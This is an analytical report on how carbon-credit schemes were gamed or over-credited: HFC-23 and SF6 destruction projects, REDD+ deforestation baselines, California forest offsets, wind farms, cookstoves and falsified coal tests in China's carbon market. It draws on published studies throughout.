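$$\text{credits} = 11{,}700 \times \min(q,\, q_{\max}) \times \min(w,\, w_{\max})$$

Here $q$ is the factory's output of HCFC-22 in tonnes and $w$ is its waste rate. The *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* (2010), by the UN's technical advisers on the CDM Methodologies Panel, explains the caps. The output cap, $q_{\max}$, was the factory's highest annual output in 2000–2004. The waste cap, $w_{\max}$, was its lowest annual waste rate in the same years or 3%, whichever was lower. Factories that had operated for fewer than three of those years could not join, so nobody could build a factory just to earn credits.

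The 3% figure was a compromise. The chemical company DuPont, whose American factory had reached 1.3%, wanted credits limited to the world's best practice. Project developers replied that their factories couldn't match it. According to Wara, the UN board settled on 3% as a rough average for developing countries.

Both caps were based on a factory's own past output and waste, which some managers had time to influence. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) points out that the UN announced the programme in 2003, but figures from 2004 still counted towards the caps. Wara found that output at participating factories grew by 50% over 2002–2004, against a forecast of 33% for the industry. This is consistent with companies inflating their baselines, but Wara acknowledges that the public data can't rule out ordinary growth in demand.

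A cap also leaves factories that would normally run below it with an incentive to produce more waste gas. If the cap is 1.8%, a factory that would normally run at a waste rate of 1.2% still gains by letting the rate rise to 1.8%.

### How factories behaved near the caps

CDM Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) analysed the factories' own monitoring reports for 17 projects. At 11 of them, the waste rate stayed at the cap or just above it. These factories' rates had varied widely in 2000–2004, and chance does not easily explain why so many then settled just above the level that earned the most credits. A rate above the cap would prove little by itself, since the cap was usually the lowest rate in the factory's own past.

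Two factories, one in China and one in Mexico, provide a more direct test. Each reached its output cap before the crediting year ended and could then earn no credits for the rest of that year, whatever its waste rate. Both had much lower waste rates during those months. The Chinese factory, in Changshu, averaged 1.1% from December 2008 to April 2009, compared with a lowest annual rate of 1.64% in 2002–2004. The difference was worth about 63 credits per tonne of HCFC-22 when credits were available.

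Two factories are a small sample, and waste rates also depend on the age of the catalyst and how hard a factory is running. But the CDM Methodologies Panel noted that the Changshu factory's output was in its usual range during those months. Schneider (2011) also found, in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it.

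Output also followed the caps. The CDM Methodologies Panel counted twelve factories that stopped production when they reached the output cap, six that produced more than the cap and two that produced less. One Chinese factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its cap, then cut production and shut down in April 2008. It restarted on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year.

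A factory that stops production when its credits run out probably wasn't making much money from HCFC-22 alone. But customers still needed refrigerant, so some of the output made for credits may have replaced output from newer factories outside the CDM, which released their HFC-23. If so, part of the claimed reduction was real. For example, if a credited factory with a 3% waste rate replaced output from a newer one with a 2% rate, two-thirds of the credits would represent real reductions in HFC-23 emissions. CDM Watch (2010) thought the uncredited factories probably had lower waste rates, which would mean the CDM issued too many credits for this output.

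Some companies didn't take the money on offer. Two factories spent several years producing less than they could have earned credits for, and three let their waste rates drift above and below the cap. CDM Watch suggests that their managers either hadn't noticed the incentive or didn't want to raise emissions for profit.

### Russia removes the caps

Joint Implementation (JI), the Kyoto Protocol's other crediting system, covered projects in countries with emission targets. Russia could approve its own projects, with no international body checking them.

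Two Russian chemical sites joined, KCKK Polymer in the Kirov region and HaloPolymer in Perm. Both made HCFC-22 and also sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas for electrical equipment. Some SF6 escapes during production, and each tonne counted as 23,900 tonnes of CO2. The two sites therefore had four plants between them, which earned credits through three projects. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, describe how the rules for these projects changed:

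| Project | Waste gas | Safeguards against making extra waste |
|---|---|---|
| Kirov | HFC-23 and SF6 | Applied in 2008 and 2009, removed in June 2011 with effect from January 2010 |
| Perm | HFC-23 | Same as Kirov |
| Perm | SF6 | Never applied; approved in 2011–2012 with credits backdated to January 2008 |

Starting in the second quarter of 2011, waste generation at the two projects that dropped their safeguards rose abruptly to levels the plants had never reached, and it stayed high. Most of the increase came from producing more waste per unit of output. Growing demand for refrigerant would have raised output instead, so it can't be the main explanation.

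Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that the four plants received 28–33 million excess credits, or 66–79% of all the credits they earned for periods without safeguards. At the mid-2011 price of just over €10, the excess credits would have been worth around €300 million. The price later fell below €1, so what the companies earned depended on when they sold.

Comparing the same plants before and after a rule change is close to a natural experiment, but in a true one the change would have come from outside. Here the operators themselves removed the safeguards, according to SEI's *Joint Implementation undermined global climate ambition, study finds*, a summary by the research institute that published the report. They may have done so because they already planned to make more waste. This makes it harder to separate the effect of the rule from the operators' intentions, but it strengthens the case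 that they acted deliberately.

The evidence on SF6 in Perm is weaker. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* (2015) gives a waste rate of 16.9% for 2008–2010, compared with 2% before the plant could earn credits. But the company didn't draw up its SF6 project until 2011–2012. The managers may have expected to claim credits for the earlier years later, as happened with many JI projects, or the figures may be unreliable. Russia's official inventory shows SF6 emissions of 28 to 53 tonnes a year in 2000–2007, while the claimed reductions from the Kirov and Perm projects totalled 93 to 199 tonnes a year.

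The paperwork for the two HFC-23 projects is also contradictory. According to the original documents, the sites already burned some of their HFC-23 before the projects began, which lowered the baseline. In 2011 the operators declared this inaccurate and said they had burned none. One auditing firm confirmed the first version and another confirmed the second, so at least one of them approved a false statement. The second auditor also failed to flag reports that more HFC-23 had been burned than generated. The evidence supports gaming but doesn't establish fraud, because it doesn't show whether the false statement was deliberate. The companies did not respond when the journal *Nature* asked for comment.

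Under JI, a country had to cancel one unit of its national emissions budget for each credit it issued. This should have forced Russia to make up for excess credits with emissions cuts. But after the collapse of Soviet industry, Russia's emissions were far below its Kyoto target. Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that Russia could therefore cover the extra credits from its surplus without cutting anything, while the buyers emitted more.

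### Did the CDM projects raise emissions overall?

In the CDM the caps stayed in place, and they could also leave a factory with too few credits. Munnings and colleagues compared both kinds of error for 12 projects between 2006 and 2013. They used three scenarios for what the factories would have emitted without the CDM, and applied the caps as the UN had set them, including any inflation of the baseline years. The results, in tonnes of HFC-23, were:

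| Emissions without the CDM | Credits with no real cut | Real cuts without credits | Net effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

The researchers think the two errors probably roughly cancelled out, as in the intermediate scenario. Under other assumptions about how much companies manipulated the system, their estimates range from an increase of 147 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent to a decrease of 555 million.

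The low scenario looks too pessimistic about the credits. It assumes that factories would have started installing incinerators in 2005 anyway, yet Munnings and colleagues knew of none in developing countries that had done so outside the CDM. The high scenario looks too generous, because it applies the growth of the whole industry, including new factories, to old ones. The intermediate scenario is more plausible, but it relies on one expert's view of how much a single factory could grow. The −15 deserves little weight, because the near-perfect balance depends on that growth rate.

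The waste rate also affects all three scenarios, because they start from the factories' emissions in 2002, when the average rate was 3.2%. If many factories could easily have run at 1.1%, as Changshu did, they might have emitted much less without the CDM than the intermediate scenario assumes. But companies didn't yet know about the credits in 2002, so they can't have raised their rates that year to earn them.

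The total number of credits can be correct even if many factories game the rule. Suppose two factories can each earn credits for destroying up to 100 tonnes of HFC-23. The first would have made 90 tonnes without the CDM but raises this to 100, so it gets credits for 10 tonnes that it made only to earn them. The second would have made 110 tonnes anyway and burns them all, but gets credits for only 100. The 10 tonnes it burns without credit match the 10 extra tonnes credited to the first factory, so the total is right. The CDM Methodologies Panel found that some factories burned HFC-23 above their caps without receiving credits for it.

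The gaming still did harm, because it used up a safety margin that the strict caps had created. In the intermediate scenario, Munnings and colleagues estimate that the same projects would have produced a net cut of 5,129 tonnes of HFC-23 if nobody had manipulated the baseline years. That is about 76 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent at the more recent conversion rate of 14,800. In a later, less favourable meta-analysis, Probst and colleagues estimate that 68% of HFC-23 credits represented real reductions.

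### A stricter cap and a ban

CDM Watch asked the UN to lower the waste cap to 0.2%. The board suspended the crediting method in 2010, and the revised version used 1%. The choice of cap changes a factory's incentives considerably:

| Waste cap | Credits per tonne of HCFC-22 | Income at €10 a credit |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 351 | €3,510 |
| 1% | 117 | €1,170 |
| 0.2% | 23 | €234 |

With credits capped at a 1% waste rate, no factory gains by raising its rate, because even a well-run one already produces that much HFC-23. A factory can still gain by making more HCFC-22, though the gain is much smaller than before. CDM Watch (2011) argued that 1% was therefore too lax, because production could still shift from uncredited factories to credited ones. Even at 0.2%, the credits would be worth more than twice the roughly €90 cost of destruction.

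The UN's advisers on the CDM Methodologies Panel also tried to anticipate further gaming. Their *Approaches for AM0001* (2011) proposed a cap of 1.2% for factories that also burned HFC-23 from production lines outside the CDM, provided that this extra cut was at least as large as the extra credits. They noticed that a factory with only a small uncredited line could make more waste there to qualify, so they also proposed a minimum size for such lines and a deduction for any HFC-23 the lines still released.

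The new cap did not apply to existing projects until they renewed their seven-year crediting periods, and it never applied to projects that had chosen a single, non-renewable ten-year period. In June 2011, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* banned the use in the EU ETS, starting in 2013, of HFC-23 credits and credits for destroying nitrous oxide from the production of adipic acid, a raw material for nylon. Until 30 April 2013, firms could still use credits for cuts made before 2013 to cover their 2012 emissions. The Russian operators removed their safeguards in the same month that the EU adopted the ban, when they still had almost two years to sell credits to European firms.

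The Commission argued that the credits encouraged factories to produce as much HCFC-22 as the rules allowed. This undermined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, which was phasing out most uses of HCFC-22 other than as a raw material. The Commission also argued that the credits were an inefficient way to cut emissions and were drawing adipic acid production out of the EU. Munnings and colleagues object that a ban is probably unfounded if it rests only on the claim that the projects earned far more credits than their emission cuts justified. But the Commission's argument about cost holds even if the number of credits was right.

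### What happened to emissions afterwards

Paying factories for each tonne of HFC-23 they destroyed gave them a reason to make too much of it, but also a reason to keep their incinerators running. Most CDM factories destroyed more than 99.99% of the HFC-23 they generated. The incentive to destroy the gas weakened once the EU stopped buying the credits. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the factories would release about 112 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year if they left the CDM and stopped burning the gas.

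China and India then turned to direct controls, starting programmes in 2015 to cut HFC-23 emissions. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, estimated that these programmes should have lowered global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Atmospheric measurements showed that emissions rose instead.

Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required countries to destroy their HFC-23 as far as possible. According to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024), global emissions fell from a peak of 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023, equivalent to about 207 million tonnes of CO2. That was still five times the amount countries had reported for 2021. Measured emissions from eastern China, the world's largest producer of HCFC-22, were also well above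 the reported figures. Sources unrelated to HCFC-22 seem to explain only a small part of the gap, though that share is very uncertain. The measurements don't show whether the rest comes from false reports, broken incinerators or undeclared production.

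## Inflated baselines in forest, wind and cookstove credits

The developer of a forest project can earn more credits just by predicting more deforestation, whereas a chemical company that wanted more HFC-23 credits had to change how it ran its factory to make more of the gas.

REDD+ projects earn credits for reducing deforestation and forest degradation, for example by patrolling a forest and promoting sustainable land use around it. These projects supplied two-thirds of the 227.7 million forest and land-use credits traded in 2021, according to *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023). Wind farms and efficient cookstoves also earn credits against an estimate of what would have happened without them.

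### How a forecast multiplies credits

Take an invented forest that stores 500 tonnes of CO2 per hectare. Without a project, farmers and loggers would clear 1,000 hectares of it a year, and with the project they clear 800. Ignoring leakage, the project should earn

$$(1{,}000 - 800) \times 500 = 100{,}000 \text{ credits a year}$$

If the developer predicts 2,000 hectares of clearing instead, the project earns 600,000 credits. Doubling the forecast gives six times as many credits, although the same trees are standing.

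The effect is so large because credits depend on the difference between two similar numbers. If the true baseline is $b$, actual clearing is $a$ and the developer's forecast is $k$ times too high, then

$$\frac{\text{credits issued}}{\text{credits justified}} = \frac{kb - a}{b - a}$$

In a forest where 1,000 hectares would be cleared without a project, a doubled forecast would be 2,000 hectares. A project that stopped all clearing would then get twice the credits it deserved, while one that cut clearing to 950 hectares would get 21 times what it deserved. A high ratio of credits issued to credits deserved can therefore mean a badly inflated forecast, a weak project or both.

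### Choosing the comparison area

A forest that is still standing has little past deforestation to extrapolate from. So under the methods Verra approved for the first generation of REDD+ projects, the developer chose a reference area, measured how fast it had lost trees, and used that rate to forecast deforestation in the project area. A reference area close to roads and towns has usually lost trees faster than a remote one, so it produces a higher baseline.

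Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, examined the 17 projects that had published maps of their reference areas. These areas were easier to reach than the projects and had less forest left. One in Peru was right next to its project, but the average travel time to healthcare, the study's measure of remoteness, was 13.8 hours there and 25.5 hours in the project. While the projects were running, the typical reference area lost 0.69% of its forest a year, compared with 0.41% in areas the researchers had matched to the projects. With only 17 projects, the difference in forest loss could be due to chance, but the differences in access and forest cover are statistically significant.

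*Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024) mentions a project in the Democratic Republic of Congo whose reference area was about 650 km away. The reference area seems to have had more people and better access to large markets than the project area. The project's method set no numerical limit on how much the two areas could differ. A developer might still choose such an area in good faith, expecting roads and settlers to reach the project area too.

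### Choosing the model

Most of these projects used one of four approved forecasting methods, each of which left many decisions to the developer. West, Bomfim and Haya took four projects and calculated seven baselines for each, using all four methods and some of the options they allow. The results, in hectares of predicted clearing, were:

| Project | Lowest alternative | Highest alternative | Developer's own baseline |
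|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, to 2018 | 363 | 8,713 | 4,547 |
| Colombia, to 2020 | 931 | 3,166 | 8,735 |
| DR Congo, to 2020 | 11,271 | 60,512 | 66,896 |
| Peru, to 2017 | 3,092 | 77,943 | 26,528 |

On average, the highest alternative was more than 14 times the lowest. In Brazil, much of the range came from how the risk of clearing was mapped. Two of the methods forecast clearing for a whole region, use a risk map to predict where it will happen, and count only the clearing that falls inside the project. The researchers drew these maps with two standard algorithms, and one put far more of the forecast clearing inside the project than the other.

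Under the rules, developers must draw several maps and use the most accurate, but even the most accurate map can be poor. West and colleagues (2025) cite a check of nine projects that scored maps on a scale where 100% is a perfect match with past clearing. No map scored above 11.7%, and three scored below 1%.

Of the 28 alternative baselines, 23 were lower than the one the project's developer used. We would expect this if developers had picked favourable baselines, but some of the gap comes from differences in the forest data. The researchers also had to estimate the Congolese developer's baseline from other figures. The four projects can show how much choice the rules gave developers, but they are too few to show how often developers took advantage of it.

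### Enrolling land that the formula flatters

A regulator can take these choices away by setting the baseline itself. California did something close to this, and landowners could still earn credits for doing nothing.

Firms under California's cap-and-trade scheme can use credits from forests whose owners promise to keep more carbon in their trees. Owners receive most of the credits upfront, for the difference between the carbon the forest holds now and the average they say it would hold over the next 100 years without the payments. To prevent wild claims, the state doesn't let this average fall below the regional average for similar forests.

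*Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) found that 89% of the projects it analysed had baselines within 5% of this minimum. It is hard to believe that nearly all these owners would otherwise have logged their forests down to the regional average and then stopped. The rules allow these baselines because a baseline has to be legal and financially feasible but doesn't have to reflect what the owner intends. Setting a baseline near the minimum is gaming in the same way as running a factory's waste rate at the cap.

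The regional averages also led to adverse selection, in which the people who gain most from a rule's errors are the ones who sign up. In the Southern Cascades, the state pooled a wet zone near the coast with two drier ones, which gave an average of 121.8 tonnes of CO2 per acre for mixed conifer forest. Projects clustered in the wet zone, where an ordinary forest holds 150.5 tonnes per acre and its owner could claim about 29 credits per acre, before deductions, just for owning it.

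One project in New Mexico consisted mainly of Douglas fir and ponderosa pine, but the rules let it enrol as pinyon and juniper woodland, for which the state had set the average at zero. It earned 4.4 million upfront credits, and Badgley and colleagues estimate that none of them were justified.

A comparison of 65 projects with forests of the same species found that 30.0 million of 102.1 million credits (29%) were excess, with a 90% interval of 20.5 to 38.6 million. The excess credits were worth about $410 million at the time. A few projects received too few credits. The estimate is firmer than most in this field because it doesn't require a guess about what each owner would have done. But it leaves out owners who would never have logged, so the full error is probably larger.

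### Measuring what the projects achieved

Researchers can estimate what would have happened to a forest without its project by using a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of forests that had no project. The mix lost trees at the same rate as the project area before the project began.

Suppose a forest was losing 0.5% of its trees a year before a project began there. Two control forests, A and B, were losing 0.4% and 0.8%, so a mix of three parts A to one part B was also losing 0.5%. After the project starts, A loses 0.3% a year and B loses 0.7%, so the mix loses 0.4%. If the project forest loses 0.3%, the project has saved 0.1% of the forest a year. A developer whose baseline was 0.8% would claim 0.5%, which is five times the actual saving. Real studies match many years of data, as well as features such as slope and distance to roads. Because the control forests face the same commodity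 prices and national policies as the project, the method captures changes that no forecast could have included.

*Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West et al., 2020) found that the projects' baselines consistently predicted more deforestation than the synthetic controls showed. Only one of the 12 baselines had a similar trend to its control. Gaming doesn't explain the whole gap, because Brazil's government began to crack down on deforestation in 2004 and clearing fell sharply until 2012.

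That excuse is weaker for the six countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia that West and colleagues studied in 2023, because none had a comparable national decline in deforestation. Only six of 26 project sites showed some evidence of less deforestation than their controls. The developers of the 18 projects with enough data had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, but comparison with the controls justified only 5.5 million, or about 6%. The projects had issued only 62 million credits by November 2021, and 5.5 million is about 9% of that.

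*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic controls to assess 52 projects in 12 countries. Only 19% met their reported emissions targets, and evidence of avoided deforestation supported 13.2% of tradable credits. According to iDiv, a participating German research centre, about a third of the 66 sites had significantly less deforestation than expected, while 17% had more than their controls. Most of the Colombian projects overstated the risk of deforestation more than tenfold.

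Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations covering 44 projects, including the work by West and Tang. Together the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evidence justified, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 26.5. Much of the excess came from the nine biggest issuers, and without them the ratio was about 4.0. This is partly to be expected, because a project that inflates its baseline can issue more credits. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru saved more forest than they claimed.

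They also tried to separate the causes in the 17 projects with mapped reference areas. The choice of reference area accounted for about 57% of the over-crediting and forecasting models for about 78%. The total exceeds 100% because the projects' own satellite maps appear to have shown less deforestation than independent ones, which offset some of the inflation. The figure for models is what remained after the other adjustments, and the researchers call this breakdown considerably uncertain.

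### Most projects did slow deforestation

In the same synthesis, 36 of the 44 projects had less deforestation than their controls, but the difference was statistically significant in only 12. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (Guizar-Coutiño et al., 2022) found that 40 projects cut deforestation by 47% in their first five years.

These results are compatible with the ones above. In the 2022 study, forests outside the projects lost about 0.4% a year and those inside lost about 0.2%. If a project with that 0.2% loss had used a baseline of 2%, it would have claimed to save 1.8% of the forest a year when it actually saved 0.2%. It would have halved deforestation but issued nine times as many credits as it should have. Those credits may have been reasonable value for a buyer who wanted to help protect a forest, but not for one who used them to cancel out emissions.

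### The developers' objections

Verra and several carbon-credit companies rejected the findings. In its technical review, Verra called the studies by West and colleagues "patently unreliable", arguing that they compared projects with forests that were probably under no serious threat and ignored socio-economic causes of deforestation. In *Science vs West*, an opinion piece for Ecosystem Marketplace, the forest-credit company Everland said the 2023 study used much higher baselines than the projects did.

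If correct, Everland's complaint would weaken the 6% figure. It doesn't affect the later ratio of 10.7, because Swinfield and colleagues took the claimed reductions from the documents that projects used to issue credits.

Critics also argued that global satellite maps miss deforestation that the projects' own maps detect. Swinfield and colleagues found no sign of this in 36 project areas, where the global map showed a median loss of 0.26% a year and the projects reported 0.17%. They couldn't run the same test on reference areas, because project documents rarely report deforestation there.

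The objection about threats is harder to answer. A project may start in a particular place because a road or a land dispute is about to bring loggers in, and a researcher working from satellite data could easily miss this. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, asked how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. They studied 23 projects that had together claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the researchers estimated. Five had claimed too little. The best predictor the researchers could measure was how easy a place is to reach, and they used this as a yardstick:

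| Strength of the hidden factor, compared with accessibility | Projects whose claims it could justify |
|---|---|
| No hidden factor | 5 of 23 |
| Equally strong | 10 of 23 |
| Twice as strong | 15 of 23 |
| Three times as strong | 17 of 23 |

The researchers think a factor twice as strong as accessibility is implausible, and nobody has identified one. The table still leaves more doubt about individual projects than the paper's title suggests. But the six projects with the largest gaps remain over-credited even in the last row, and large gaps contribute most to the total.

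The methods also give different results for individual projects. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) compared two sets of estimates for the same 26 projects. One implied that 10.5% of the credits were real and the other 18.5%, and the correlation between projects' scores was only 0.4. So it seems safe to say that these projects issued several times too many credits overall, but the estimate for any one project is much less certain.

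### Wind farms that would have been built anyway

A wind farm's credits represent no additional cut in emissions if the developer would have built the farm without them. This is true even though the farm's output is easy to measure and an estimate of the emissions it displaces from coal and gas plants can be fairly accurate.

Calel and colleagues, whose work Probst and colleagues summarise, looked for obvious cases of this in India. Of 1,350 wind farms there, 472 had registered with the CDM on the basis that they needed the money. For around half of these, the researchers found farms that developers had built without credits even though they had weaker wind, ran at a lower share of capacity and were further from a substation. Since developers built on these worse sites without help, the better sites were very likely worth building on without it too.

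This test finds only the clearest cases, so the real share may be higher. In China, Chan and Huenteler compared 1,494 CDM wind farms with others and found no statistically significant evidence that the credited ones were less viable. Wind farms earn most of their money from electricity, and credit prices were low and volatile, so income from credits could rarely change a bank's decision about whether to lend.

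A developer who knows a project doesn't need credits, but submits a financial forecast designed to suggest it does, is deceiving the regulator. If the developer honestly believes the project needs them, the claim is at worst a mistake.

### Cookstoves that people didn't use

Cookstove projects give households a more efficient stove and earn credits for the wood the households no longer burn. The number of credits is calculated by multiplying several estimates, including how many households use the new stove, how much wood each household saves, and what share of that wood would not have grown back. If a developer puts three of these estimates at just over twice their true values, the project gets about nine times too many credits.

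Probst and colleagues report that Gill-Wiehl and colleagues recalculated these factors for 51 projects and concluded that the projects had achieved 10.9% of the reductions they claimed. The recalculation didn't cover additionality or leakage, so the true share could be lower.

Usage figures are especially weak because most projects rely on infrequent surveys. People may tell surveyors what they think they want to hear about stove use, and developers have little reason to probe. In a trial in India, Aung and colleagues gave efficient stoves to 96 of 187 households, chosen at random. About 40% of the recipients kept using their old stove as well, and the recipients as a whole didn't burn significantly less wood than the other households. Credits can be inflated without fraud, though some cookstove developers have also invented survey data. Projects that meter stoves or fuel directly had the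 lowest risk of over-crediting.

### How the project types compare

Probst and colleagues pooled 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had issued 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits to date. They estimate that 812 million of these probably don't represent real emissions reductions.

| Project type | Share of credits judged real |
|---|---|
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Forest management under California's rules | 0% |
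| Cookstoves | 11% |
| SF6 destruction | 16% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% |

Probst and colleagues recorded zero where the underlying studies found no statistically significant effect, so a small real benefit would also appear as zero. For California, one study of 90 projects found that logging fell on land owned by investment funds but rose elsewhere. On the other hand, several of the underlying studies checked only some of the ways a project can get too many credits. The overall figure of less than 16% covers only the project types that researchers have studied, which leaves out landfill gas, for example.

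### Gaming or error?

West and colleagues (2023) give three possible reasons for inflated forest baselines. Developers may have misjudged the future, the baselines may have become outdated because the rules fixed them for ten years, or developers may have inflated the baselines to sell more credits. Evidence of over-crediting alone isn't enough to determine which of these caused it.

There is some evidence that developers chose inflated baselines deliberately. California's baselines are almost exactly at the permitted minimum, which is hard to explain any other way. Swinfield and colleagues cite research showing that REDD+ developers tended to choose whichever approved method gave the higher estimate, and they found that more credible options were often available. Most of this stayed within the rules, so it was gaming at most, and some of it may have been wishful thinking by people who really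 feared for their forest.

Prices could produce the same pattern without anyone intending it. Madhavapeddy, who worked on the synthesis of 44 projects, points out in *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* (2026) that REDD+ credits sell for about $5–15 each, while a good rainforest project in Sierra Leone worked out at around £73 a tonne. A developer with an accurate baseline has far fewer credits to sell at the same low price and may go out of business. The developers who remain will then tend to have high baselines, even if they got them by luck.

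### Repairs up to 2026

The scandal gave buyers a reason to care about quality. By 2026, when the University of Cambridge published *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*, the market had shrunk to about a quarter of its 2022 value of $2 billion. *An Autopsy of the Voluntary Carbon Market* (Panizza, Tripoli and Weder di Mauro, 2026) found that firms that stopped buying credits after 2023 cut their own direct emissions by about 20% relative to firms that kept buying. The firms that quit may have been planning bigger cuts anyway, but an attempt to correct for such differences raised the estimate to nearly 60%, which seems too large to take at face value. If even part of the effect is real, cheap credits had been weakening firms' efforts to cut their own emissions.

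#### Independent baselines

Under Verra's new method, VM0048, developers can no longer choose a reference area. Independent data providers, who have no direct stake in the number of credits, calculate the average deforestation rate across a whole region or country over the previous five to six years. The rating firm Calyx Global notes in *The REDD controversy* that Verra has also cut the life of a baseline from ten years to six. ART TREES, a standard for governments, works similarly.

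This removes much of the developer's freedom, but the baseline is still a forecast. *Uncertainties in deforestation emission baseline methodologies and implications for carbon markets* (2023) tested forecasts for 2,794 jurisdictions and found that the typical one missed the actual deforestation rate by 78%. Random errors might cancel out across many jurisdictions, but a government that expects deforestation to fall has more reason to join, which is adverse selection again. A government could also let clearing rise for a few years before joining to raise its baseline. VM0048 still uses a model to divide the regional forecast among individual projects, so some of the old problem with risk maps could return.

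#### Crediting after the fact

Swinfield and colleagues want projects to earn credits only after researchers have compared them with similar forests over the same period. This would make developers' income less predictable, because the number of credits would depend partly on what happened in the other forests. It wouldn't delay payment, because developers already have to wait for measurements of their own forest before they receive credits.

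Of the available repairs, this one deals most directly with inflated forecasts because it removes the forecast. Standards have begun to adopt it for tree planting and forest management, but not yet for avoided deforestation. But West and colleagues (2023) warn that someone could deliberately damage the control forests to make a project look better, and that long projects may run out of suitable controls. Because the methods disagree, a developer who could choose among them would also have a new way to inflate credits, so someone else has to choose the method in advance. Honest crediting would also yield far fewer credits, so prices would have to rise for projects to survive.

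#### The Paris Agreement mechanism

The UN's new crediting rules start the baseline below business as usual, by 10% in the example given earlier. For the invented forest, that lowers an honest forecast of 1,000 hectares to 900 and cuts the project's credits from 100,000 to 50,000. It lowers the inflated forecast of 2,000 hectares to 1,800 and cuts the credits from 600,000 to 500,000. A flat discount therefore removes half the credits of a developer who forecasts honestly, but only a sixth of the credits of one who inflates the forecast.

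The mechanism issued its first credits in February 2026, to a cookstove project in Myanmar. In June a group of campaign organisations called for the credits to be suspended. According to Global Forest Coalition's *First UN Paris Agreement "High-Integrity" Carbon Credits Linked to Myanmar Junta* (2026), the project worked through institutions under the military government's control and in areas of armed conflict. The groups also questioned its monitoring, its verification and the reductions it claimed. Checking how often households use a stove is difficult even in peacetime. But the groups oppose carbon offsetting, and their accusations don't establish how many of the credits are real.

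## False data and checkers paid by the firms they check

Even a badly inflated forest baseline is hard to prove dishonest, because it is a forecast. But coal tests and household surveys record things that happened, so knowingly inventing their results is fraud. In China's carbon market and at the cookstove company CQC, people falsified this kind of data before it reached a verifier.

### From the sample to the permit

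A coal-fired power station can calculate its emissions from the coal it burns and the carbon in that coal. A cookstove project relies on household surveys. In both cases the figure passes through several hands:

| Step | Coal power station | Cookstove project | Who could notice a false figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Staff collect coal and mix it into a monthly sample | Surveyors pick a small number of households | Colleagues, or an inspector who takes a second sample |
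| Measure | A laboratory tests the carbon content | Surveyors record stove use and fuel savings | The laboratory, or the household |
| Report | The firm or a consultancy fills in the formula | The developer fills in the formula | Anyone who compares the report with the original records |
| Verify | A verifier checks the report | A verifier checks the report | An authority that repeats some of the checks |
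| Settle | The firm surrenders allowances | A registry issues credits | Hardly anyone, because the arithmetic is correct |

The later checks mostly test whether the figures agree with the documents behind them. If a coal test result is false, a verifier who repeats the whole calculation gets the same wrong answer as the firm, so someone has to test the coal itself to find the error.

### Coal samples in China

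China's national carbon market began trading in July 2021 with more than 2,000 power companies, which emitted roughly 4.5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. Each power station receives free allowances in proportion to the electricity and heat it produces. If its coal appears to contain less carbon, it needs fewer allowances for the same output. Assuming that all the carbon burns, the calculation is

$$\text{emissions} = \text{heat in the coal} \times \text{carbon per unit of heat} \times \frac{44}{12}$$

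where the last term converts carbon into CO2. A firm without a valid test of its coal had to use a default value of 33.56 tonnes of carbon per terajoule of heat. Ordinary power-station coal contains about 26 or 27.

Setting the default so high made sense because it gives almost every firm a reason to test. With a default near the average, firms burning high-carbon coal would skip the test and use the default, and emissions would be under-reported overall. But a high default also makes a document that looks like a valid test very valuable.

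Take an invented power station that burns coal with 10,000 terajoules of heat a year and receives exactly enough allowances for its true emissions:

| Carbon value used | Tonnes per terajoule | Reported emissions | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 26.5 | 972,000 t | 0 |
| Original default | 33.56 | 1,231,000 t | 259,000 t |
| Default from 2022 | 30.85 | 1,131,000 t | 160,000 t |

In the market's first compliance period, the rules capped the shortfall a firm had to cover at 20% of its verified emissions, or 246,000 tonnes for this power station. At 50 yuan an allowance, roughly the 2021 price, a test result would save the station 12.3 million yuan.

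The government made matters worse by publishing the allocation rules for 2019 and 2020 at the end of December 2020, after firms had burned the coal for those years. A firm that had neither tested its coal nor kept samples could no longer get a real test result. It could either accept the default and pay for emissions it hadn't produced, or make up a result.

Some firms had help falsifying their data. In July 2021 the Ministry of Ecology and Environment publicised the case of a company in Inner Mongolia whose emissions report relied on altered coal tests. Someone had cut off the QR codes that would have let a reader check the tests. The ministry then sent inspection teams around the country, and in March 2022 it named four service companies. It said that Zhongtan Nengtou, a Beijing consultancy, had altered test reports and told clients to prepare false coal samples. It accused a testing laboratory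 in Liaoning of issuing false reports, and two verification companies of signing off reports without checking them properly.

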